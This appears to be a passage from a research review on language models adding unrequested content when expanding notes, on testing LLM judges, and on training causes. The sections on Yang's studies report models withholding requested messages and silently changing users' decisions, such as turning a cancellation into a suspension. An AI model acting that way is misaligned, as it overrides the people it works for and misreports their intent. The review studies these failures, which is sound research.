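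The checklist required judges to examine each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject a text for any added or dropped point, even if the gist matched. Without it, judges sometimes mentioned a change but still approved the text. In one example, a source's claim that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding was changed to "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only edit but approved it within a rewrite, calling it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also suggests that some judges detect an error without flagging it.

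In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 had another possible shift in meaning besides the planted change. These extra shifts should have given the judges more reason to reject the rewrites, so they can't easily explain the rise in approvals. They do make the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a passage for one of these shifts and still missed the planted change.

Kaliutau also included no faithful full paraphrases, so we don't know how many good rewrites the checklist would make judges reject. The only acceptable versions were original passages with a heading added. GLM rejected 8 of 77 with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it.

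The planted changes were all distortions of commitments in the source, not new claims like the heaters, so the results apply to additions only by analogy. They are still a warning, because an expansion always resembles the rewrite more than it resembles a change made on its own. Almost every sentence in an expansion differs from the notes, so an added "morning" doesn't stand out.

### How accurate current judges are

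In 2024, detectors did barely better than chance on FaithBench, a set of 660 difficult summaries that Bao and colleagues had people label. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 58%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56%, but Bao and colleagues had used it to help choose the summaries, which probably lowered its score.

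Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested newer judges on the clearer FaithBench cases. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8% balanced accuracy, which rose to 84.0% when its prompt also contained nine other human-labelled summaries of the same article. With those examples, it correctly flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. It also flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose only fault was "benign" content, meaning additions that general knowledge supports and readers would accept. A researcher who tests many models on the same notes could use this method by labelling a few expansions by hand and including them in the judge's prompt.

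*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used more recent automatic judges on a task close to expanding notes. Models turned short lists of facts into sentences, which human annotators and the judges rated for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5 matched the human rating for 68% of 540 texts and came within one point for 89%. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it for 55%.

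An automatic judge can agree well with people overall and still be biased. Kimi K3, the main judge in that study, scored texts higher than people did, by 0.35 points when the supplied facts were true and by 0.16 when they had been made false. A text based on unusual notes could therefore get a lower score than an equally faithful text based on ordinary ones.

Judges are much worse at finding omissions than added or altered content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A judge can look for an added claim in the source, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the text to check.

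Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge list the facts in a medical consultation and look for each one in the note, much as the claim pipeline checks each of the user's points. Their more sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Five short notes about a boiler should be easier to check than a consultation, but recall still needs a separate test.

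### Testing a judge before using it

To test the judge, a researcher can start with expansions that a person has confirmed contain no additions, such as the 30-word boiler notice. The researcher plants one known addition in some copies and harmlessly rewords others, then counts how often the judge misses a planted addition and how often it raises a false alarm on a reworded copy.

| Type | Planted addition | Harmless change |
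|---|---|---|
| Added qualifier | "We are deeply sorry" | "We apologise" |
| Added link | "The boiler failed on Tuesday night because of a faulty pump" | "The boiler stopped working on Tuesday night" |
| Elaboration | "An engineer will come on Friday morning" | "An engineer will visit on Friday" |
| Standalone new point | "Portable heaters are available from the office" | "The engineer is coming about the boiler" |

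Each addition should appear in both the plain notice and a fully reworded one, because Kaliutau found a large difference between the two. The reworded notices also need versions without additions, to show whether a strict checklist makes the judge reject good paraphrases.

Additions planted to test the judge should be plausible. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that found 9 of 12 absurd insertions, most of them about a "dolphin choir", but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. The numbers are small, but absurd insertions are clearly a poor substitute for realistic ones, such as an invented appointment time.

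Even plausible planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that checks answers drawn from databases. Its judge-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

People need to label a random sample of claims from real expansions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include claims that the judge accepted, because checking only flagged claims reveals false alarms but not misses. It should also be separate from any examples used to improve the judge's instructions. Kochelka and colleagues adjusted their instructions using DeepSeek on one set of texts. DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by a weighted kappa, fell from 0.555 on that set to 0.350 on new texts.

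Results should be broken down by type of addition, because an average depends on which additions happen to be in the sample. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* found that judges detected wrong doses and patient identifiers much better than missing steps or misused evidence. A judge that always catches invented objects, such as a heater, but misses invented causes could have a good average and still be a poor choice for checking expansions of notes without conjunctions.

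It is also sensible to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Other evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews one study in which judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and another in which self-preference disappeared when the instructions focused on facts. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that a judge may rate its own family higher because those answers are better. Checking claims against notes is a factual task, so the bias may be small, but using another family takes little extra effort.

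### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978 can correct its count. The claims that a judge flags are a mixture of real additions and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives:

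true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of claims, catches 70% of real additions and wrongly flags 10% of supported claims. The corrected rate of additions is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or about 33%. In a set of 1,000 claims, about 333 would be additions. The judge would catch 233 of them, miss 100 and wrongly flag 67 supported claims, for a total of 300 flags. The raw rate of 30% is close to the true rate only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The correction can't identify which claims are the 100 missed additions.

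The judge's error rates are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 additions and 100 supported claims to measure the judge's errors, the 95% interval for the example would run from about 23% to 43%. The interval should be wider when many claims come from the same text, because those claims are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, and one could resample whole expansions in the same way.

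With a judge this weak, the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen claims and found additions in a third of them, the interval would be about 27% to 40%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone. In the boiler example, a judge that caught 90% of additions with the same false-alarm rate would be accurate enough.

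### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unstable when the judge flags real additions only slightly more often than supported claims. If the two rates were 30% and 20%, the formula would divide by 0.10, so a two-point error in the flagged rate would change the answer by 20 points.

The correction also works badly when additions are rare. If only 1% of claims were additions, the judge in the example would flag 10.6% of claims, and about 14 in every 15 flags would be false alarms. Overestimating the false-alarm rate by two points would then make the corrected rate negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) warns that for something found in about one in a thousand records, any noticeable false-alarm rate makes the corrected count meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations, and concludes that even then the true rate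 can't be narrowed to any range without human labels.

Error rates measured on planted additions can also bias the result. If the judge caught 90% of planted additions but only 70% of real ones, using 90% in the example would give a corrected rate of 25% instead of 33%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the human-labelled sample in the same way as the data being measured.

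Comparing two writing models is riskier still. The correction remains valid when one model adds more than the other, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the rates differed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The same problem could arise with expanded notes if one model mostly invents causes and the other mostly invents offers of help.

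The safer method is to label a separate random sample for each writing model. Fiedler had the best results with PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge flags a different share of the full set than of the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

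## How much models add, and whether writers notice

Published rates of added content range from under 2% to almost 97%. Models differ, but much of that spread comes from what researchers gave the models, what they asked for and how they counted additions. None of the studies below used private working notes like the building manager's. The closest study used a few criticisms of a scientific paper.

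### Peer reviews built from a few criticisms

Zou and colleagues gathered 12,660 published peer reviews of 4,057 scientific conference papers, all from before 2022, when few reviewers could have used a language model. To imitate a reviewer who supplies the main points and leaves the writing to a model, they took three to five criticisms from each review and asked a model that also saw the paper to develop them into a complete review. For comparison, they had models paraphrase the full human reviews. They call the dataset InsightTrace.

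GPT-4o then labelled each sentence, except very short ones, by how much of its meaning a reader could infer from the human material. It did not have the paper at this stage, so details that the writing model had taken from the paper counted as unsupported.

| Task | Model | Fully supported | Partly supported | Wholly new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the criticisms | GPT-4o | 26.8% | 68.8% | 4.5% |
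| Expand the criticisms | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 22.5% | 70.1% | 3.1% |
| Expand the criticisms | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.8% | 86.0% | 4.8% |
| Paraphrase the full review | GPT-4o | 90.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Paraphrase the full review | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Paraphrase the full review | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

The models mostly elaborated on the reviewer's points instead of raising separate ones, so most additions are in the same sentence as a criticism the reviewer wants to keep. Similarly, the added word "morning" in the boiler notice is in the same sentence as the engineer's visit.

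Surprisingly few sentences were wholly new, given that a complete review normally summarises the paper and names its strengths, and the models had received only criticisms. GPT-4o may have applied the "partly supported" label too readily, since it could use it whenever any part of an idea seemed to come from the reviewer. It was also judging its own writing in one of the three cases. The share of sentences that went beyond the criticisms in some way (73% to 91%) is therefore more reliable than the split between "partly supported" and "wholly new".

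A different problem is that the table's 5.5% figure for GPT-4o's paraphrases doesn't match the dataset. In the training portion of Zou and colleagues' dataset, only 57 of GPT-4o's 50,000 paraphrased sentences, about 0.1%, are labeled "wholly new". The counts for expansions are much closer to the table's percentages.

Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort ideas by possible source. Among the partly supported ideas, 30% were generic points that someone could make without reading the paper, and 29% repeated something the paper states. Another 25% were judgements of the kind a reviewer makes, and 13% drew on outside knowledge. Ideas that came entirely from a model were more often generic (45%) or already in the paper (39%). A model that expands the boiler notes has no paper to repeat, so it has to rely much more on generic material, such as that pumps fail.

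The extra text did not make the reviews more exact. About 14% of the points in expanded reviews named something concrete, such as a table or an equation, compared with 23% in human reviews. Judge models also marked 49% of the checkable claims in expanded reviews as wrong, compared with 34% in human reviews and 25% in reviews that models wrote from the paper alone. But the judges agreed very little on these questions, so human readers need to confirm the differences.

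### A memoir written from daily quotations

Renze examined a case in which the models were given far less material. In 2025, OpenAI's models drafted 366 first-person entries about Renze's life, one for each day of the year, for a gift book. The entries averaged about 543 words. According to the records Renze recovered, the models had a template, two sample days with some personal facts, and one quotation for each entry.

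The following year, agents based on Claude compared the main scene of each entry with Renze's two memoirs, talks and other records. Renze ruled on only four points. The records supported the scene in 12 of the 366 entries, and the other 354 (96.7%) failed.

| Result | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The records support the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
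| Nothing in the records to anchor the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| The records contradict the entry | 19 | 5.2% |

Only the 19 contradicted entries were demonstrably wrong. The other failed entries may still be true, since most of what happens in a life leaves no record. Some false claims recurred across the year, including children Renze does not have and ocean voyages Renze never made. Such repetition could make an invention look more credible to a reader.

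Two other models each rated 60 of the entries. They agreed with the original audit 95.0% and 98.3% of the time on whether an entry passed, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every entry fails. Agreement on the four categories was lower, at 63.3% (κ = 0.387) and 81.7% (κ = 0.573). For example, one entry described 80-hour weeks at Evernote, the note-taking company. Renze did work there, but no record gives those hours, and the raters disagreed about whether a real employer was enough to make the setting real.

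The finding that most entries put invented scenes in real settings is therefore much less certain than the overall failure rate. That category's share was 62% in the original audit but 43% and 82% in the two re-ratings. In a later test, another rater read 60 of the original entries alongside excerpts from the records and put 16 (27%) in that category. In 43 of the others, this rater found nothing to anchor the scene.

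Newer models did no better with the same inputs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote 60 of the days, and no scene passed. Renze then gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from the records and told it to use only what the excerpts supported and to say when it lacked information. Ten of the 60 entries passed. Some of the other 50 may not be inventions. The excerpts were chosen to match each day's quotation and might not have included a suitable event. The raters also saw only excerpts, so they could have failed a scene that the full records supported.

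The request made a high failure rate almost inevitable, because nobody could write 543 words of accurate autobiography from a quotation. The audit also covers only one person's book.

### Expanded essays

Abdulhai and colleagues started from more substantial material, 86 student essays with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised their own drafts in response to the comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with several instructions, one of which was to expand the ideas "with more detail and depth".

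The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each revision moved from its draft. The models' revisions moved further than the students' did, and in more similar directions. For expansions, the reported shift was 0.383 for GPT-5 mini, 0.354 for Gemini and 0.199 for Claude.

These figures do not measure how much the models added, because omissions and rewording also shift an embedding. One would also expect a model told to expand an essay to change it more than a student who was only revising it. Results from another instruction suggest that the prompt's wording matters a great deal. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this instruction as asking for minimal edits, but it told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The shifts were 0.294 for GPT-5 mini, 0.312 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude. Claude's shift was larger under this instruction than when it was told to expand the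 essay.

Expanding a text can also remove things from it. One student joked that self-driving cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*. Gemini's expansion dropped this personal touch and added the nearly empty claim that the cars' spread through society "presents a complex dual potential".

### Letters with added apologies

Models can also add content because of something earlier in the conversation. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. After ten rounds, the executive changed course and asked for either a message offering Alex the job back or one announcing an outside search for a replacement.

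The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs and withheld it in the rest. Two judge models checked the 197 messages for changes the executive had not requested, and Yang decided the 30 cases where they disagreed. Such changes appeared in 71 of the 197 messages (36%).

| Model | Messages written, out of 45 | Messages with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 (66%) |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 (38%) |
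| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 (35%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 (75%) |

Claude wrote only four messages, so its percentage means little. Nearly all of DeepSeek's changes added an apology, self-blame or a conciliatory tone. Some of these might count as permitted additions, since an employer offering someone their job back could well apologise. An admission of fault is riskier, because Alex could later use it against the company.

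It is unclear how much the long conversation caused these changes. Without any earlier conversation, five of the models wrote all 130 messages that Yang requested, so the history seems to explain why models withheld some of them. But that comparison did not test whether the models changed the content. Gemini altered 7 of 15 messages when the executive had wavered during the conversation and only 1 of 29 otherwise, which suggests that the history also affected content. DeepSeek altered 28 of 29 job offers but only 1 of 15 search announcements, and it might have apologised in the job offers even without the earlier discussion.

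A person who pastes a few notes into a new chat gives the model no such history, so 36% is not an estimate for ordinary expansions. The result is more relevant to someone who discusses a problem with an assistant for an hour and then asks it to write an email about it.

In a second scenario, a simulated founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 model responses provided an email that said so. Another 36 told the board that the plan to sell shares to the public was merely on hold, which, in the terms used for expansions, distorts the founder's main point. The other 45 withheld the email.

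Models sometimes add opinions to fiction too. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for unrequested moral lessons in 24 creative-writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash and found them in only a quarter, even though one request was designed to provoke moralising. In that request, the hero learns that lying was the only way to save the day. The three researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as moralising (κ = 0.446).

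### Medical notes from recorded visits

AI scribes work from a whole consultation, which usually contains far more than the finished note needs. Their task is therefore closer to summarising than to expanding, so they probably add less and omit more than a model expanding five short notes.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating physicians used it to produce 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18.0% of these drafts and invented content in 11.5%. Another 9.3% included something from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. The physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could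 cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these drafts wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

These rates include only errors the physicians noticed, and they depend on the survey's definitions. The survey counted content as invented only if it was both inaccurate and absent from the conversation, so a correct detail that nobody had mentioned did not count. It defined omissions more broadly, as anything the physician would have included when writing the note without the scribe.

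*One note in three* compared three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and others were written scenarios. Models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and other models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 177 notes (31.3%). Additions accounted for 29% of the surviving errors, omissions 23% and incorrect statements 34%. The true share of omissions may be higher, since Fox and colleagues, the same research team, found that model judges are poor at detecting them.

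Many of the additions filled in details that a medical note normally contains. One patient said the pain had started "yesterday", but the note gave the time as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". When no name was audible in a recording, one scribe called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. A notice about an engineer's visit also usually gives a time of day, which may be why a model would write "Friday morning" when the notes say only "Fri".

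The scribes may have invented such details more often in the test than they would in a clinic, because they had no access to patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

People also add content when they write up a recording. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), physicians and Suki's AI scribe wrote notes for the same 97 recorded visits. Clinicians found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, according to the figures quoted in *One note in three*. The physicians' rate makes the scribe's look much less alarming, although Suki ran the comparison itself and each rater answered only a yes-or-no question about hallucination.

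### Why these rates cannot be averaged

The results differ in what the models received and in what the researchers counted:

| Study | Input | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Three to five criticisms and a paper | Sentences that go beyond the criticisms | 73–91% |
| Renze | A quotation, a template and two sample days | Entries whose main scene the records do not support | 96.7% |
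| Yang | A ten-round conversation and a request | Messages with an unrequested change | 36% |
| Taylor and colleagues | A recorded medical visit | Drafts in which the physician noticed invented content | 11.5% |
| *One note in three* | A recorded or scripted consultation | Notes with at least one error of any kind | 31.3% |

The measured rate of additions can vary widely with the unit alone. In the 45-word boiler notice, four of the eight claims are additions (50%), three of the four sentences contain an addition (75%), and the notice as a whole counts as one text with additions (100%).

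A low rate per sentence and a high rate per note can describe similar texts. *One note in three* cites an earlier study in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences from model-written medical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each sentence in a 25-sentence note independently had that chance of containing a hallucination, about 31% of notes would contain at least one. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think one model was twenty times worse than the other.

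The standard of proof matters just as much. In *One note in three*, the reviewers had to reject a suspected error if there was any reasonable defence of what the scribe wrote. When the researchers told the same model to apply a less strict standard of proof, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of the same sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard and the reviewing model.

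Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition counts. Zou and colleagues included details that were correct according to the paper, while Taylor and colleagues counted invented content only if it was inaccurate. MirageBench's average of 41.6% covers a different category, unsupported guesses about invented people, and PIC-Bench's headline figure combines additions with omissions.

The task can affect how much a model adds more than any of the factors above. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) studied model cards, which are documents that describe machine-learning models. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move the contents of 48 existing cards into a standard template without adding anything. It rarely invented content, and the median card lost only 4.5% of its items. When a model instead wrote cards for the same 48 systems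 from papers and technical files, 46% of the cards contained at least one incorrect section. The two results use different measures, but only the first task gave the model all the content it needed.

An average of all these rates would mainly reflect which tasks researchers happened to study. Comparisons within one study are more useful because the input and the counting method stay the same. For example, DeepSeek altered 66% of its messages in Yang's test and GPT-5.5 altered 20%. This is a real difference between the models in that situation, though their rates might be different for other kinds of writing.

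### Whether writers notice

A writer can feel that a text does not sound like them without noticing any particular addition. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write a large part of the essay.

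The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without access did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The heavy users had chosen how much to rely on the model, so this comparison is not randomized. People who cared less about the essay may have been both more willing to let a model write it and easier to satisfy.

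The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access to a model. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays failed to convey the users' real opinions. But they did not ask participants for their views on money beforehand, so they cannot tell how many had a stronger opinion than their essay expressed, or how many noticed the difference.

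Yang came closer to testing whether people notice a specific change. In an online experiment, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment, decided to withdraw it and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. Sixty of them received a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to draw attention to the change. Forty-five of the 60 (75%) sent the altered letter, 7 sent a corrected one and 8 sent nothing.

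They did not seem to think the assistant had interfered. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much it had tried to change their mind at 2.4 on average, compared with 2.6 among people who received the correct letter.

However, some of the 45 people may have noticed the change. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment. Some may have read the letter and preferred its version, and others may have changed their minds anyway, as 43% of the people who received the correct letter did. The remaining 11 said they still wanted to cancel, although the letter they had just sent did not do that. They are the clearest sign that people overlooked the change, but Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent the letter.

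The letter in the experiment was also harder to correct than a normal draft, because participants could approve it, hold it or ask for changes, but could not edit it themselves. If they asked only for a different tone, the new version still suspended the investment. Nobody had real money at stake, so people may have read less carefully than they would in real life. But the letter changed the main decision, which should be easier to spot than one added word such as "morning".

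Physicians who use a scribe have more reason to read carefully, since they sign the note and were present at the visit. In the trial that Taylor and colleagues describe, the vendor measured edits to 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of a note's words, and physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. Some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%.

These figures do not show how many errors remained in the final notes. The edited notes and the rated drafts were separate samples, and 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems, so an unedited note may have needed no correction. A physician who changed many words may have been editing for style and still missed an invented symptom.

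People can notice some changes to their own notes, as the therapist in Ontario did with "has anxiety", but complaints and edits show only what people caught. To measure what they miss, researchers would have to label the additions in an expansion before giving it to the person who wrote the notes, then check which additions remain when that person is ready to send it.

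## Why training leads models to add content

Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example requests and answers, and *preference training* adjusts it towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. Either of the later stages could teach a model to add content when it expands notes. Additions are probably more frequent when the requested text is long or the notes are missing facts.

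Most of the evidence comes from other tasks:

| Proposed cause | Evidence from expanding notes or similar input | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts contain more than their notes | Partial: training on well-matched pairs helped, but the gain may have other causes | Strong for older systems that turned data into text |
| Raters prefer longer, fuller answers | None direct | Good evidence of the preference, less of its effect on additions |
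| Alignment training changes how models treat a source | None direct | Good evidence from summaries, but mainly of distortions |
| The requested text is long | Mostly arithmetic: short notes run out | Good evidence from summaries and biographies |
| The notes leave out needed facts | Partial: extra source material helped slightly with a memoir | Good evidence from questions with planted gaps |

### Training texts that contain more than the notes

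To train a model to expand notes, a developer needs many pairs of notes and finished texts. Few people keep both, so developers often start with finished texts and have a model write the matching notes or instructions. This method is called *instruction backtranslation*.

Suppose a real notice reads "The boiler failed on Tuesday night because of a faulty pump", and a model shortens it to "boiler failed Tue night". During fine-tuning, another model receives the short note and has to predict the original notice word by word. Its training loss is:

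loss = −Σ log P(next word of the notice | the notes and the earlier words)

The loss is high whenever the model gives a low probability to the words about the pump. Nothing in the note suggests a pump, so the model can only reduce the loss by learning what such notices usually contain, for example that they often give a cause after reporting a failure and that pumps often break.

If 60% of the training notices give a cause that their notes lack, and the notes don't indicate which ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives "because" a probability of 60% where the cause would begin. The model will then invent a cause about 60% of the time if it samples words according to their probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most likely next word.

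Some published training pairs have inputs that omit details found in the target text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on books by 30 living authors. They split the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. In one excerpt, from a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator buys two large coffees with six sugars each and takes trazodone, Ambien and Nembutal. The description mentions coffees and "sleep-inducing medications", but not the sugars or the names of the drugs. To reproduce the excerpt, the model has to add such details itself.

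Training a model to invent details is useful for fiction. In blind comparisons, expert writers preferred human excerpts to AI ones in 82.7% of cases when the models had only seen examples in a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpts in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also taught the model each author's style, so invented details may have contributed little to the change. Still, a developer who used the same method on office notices would be rewarding the model for inventing details, such as pumps.

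Backtranslation is also common in larger datasets. For *Suri* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo turned each finished text into a summary of its content and about ten constraints. For *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 237,000 training examples from web documents on the humanities and social sciences. Each instruction summarises a document's key points, and a model given the whole document then writes the answer.

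Peng and colleagues show the document to the model that writes the answer to reduce hallucination, and the details in the answer may all be correct. But the model later trained on the pair is given only the instruction, so any detail in the answer that isn't in the instruction is an addition. They check that the instruction matches the document, but only on core content and key points, so a missing detail such as "morning" could easily pass. Showing the document to the answering model raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from 55.2 to 57.8. None of these benchmarks measures additions to a user's notes, so a developer could adopt the method without noticing any increase in additions.

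Researchers met the same problem earlier in systems that turned tables into text. The WikiBio dataset pairs tables of facts about people with text from their Wikipedia biographies. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) found that 62% of WikiBio's texts mention information missing from the table. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) describes how texts with extra facts lead models to invent content, while texts that skip part of the table lead them to omit it.

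According to *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024), these mismatches are hard to eliminate because the data and the text often come from different sources and the data is more compact than the text. Backtranslation derives notes from the finished text, so they should rarely contradict it, but notes are compact too, and shortening a text always leaves something out.

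The best experimental evidence is also from this older work. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, 2019) reports that up to 40% of the examples in E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, left out or added information. Training on a cleaned version reduced the rate of wrong, missing or added facts by up to 97% without making the text less fluent. In that setting, mismatched examples evidently caused most of the errors. But the 97% figure is the best case and counts omissions as well as additions. The systems were also small networks that learned almost everything from this one dataset.

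He et al. come closest to testing this explanation on expanding notes. They extracted lists of claims from finished texts and kept only the pairs in which the text and its claims matched closely. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs raised its average F1 from 69.1 to 81.9 on tasks that required including every claim, and its precision from 73.6 to 87.6 on tasks that only forbade additions. These results fit the explanation, but the comparison is with the same model before this training, so some of the gain may come from practice at the task.

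A cleaner experiment would pair one collection of notices with two sets of notes. One set would list every claim, and the other would leave out the causes. The researcher would train a copy of the same model on each set and test both copies on new notes. If the copy trained on notes without causes invented more causes than the other copy but no more appointment times, the gaps in its training notes would be the likely reason.

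### A preference for longer, fuller answers

Preference training often uses a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. Developers train it on preference pairs so that a larger difference in score means a higher chance that people would prefer the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Another method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. With either method, if raters choose longer answers more often, the model can learn to write more.

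Raters also don't know the facts behind private notes. A rater comparing two boiler notices can see that one offers residents portable heaters, but not that the office has none. The fuller notice looks more helpful to the rater, although the manager would choose the other one. Choosing the fuller notice teaches the model to make such offers.

Judge models often prefer longer texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held the summaries to a set length, which reduced the difference to about one word, the longer one won 57%. Part of the original preference may have been sensible, since a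 longer summary can include more of the article.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing 50 answers with longer versions that elaborate without adding new facts. Three judge models favoured the longer versions, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, scoring −0.12.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's, using answers rewritten to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Models preferred the lengthened version in 60.1% of cases. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward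 models pick up weak patterns in their training data and exaggerate them.

Their example of a lengthened answer also has more content. The short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for detail. If the short version were a user's notes, all of these details would be additions.

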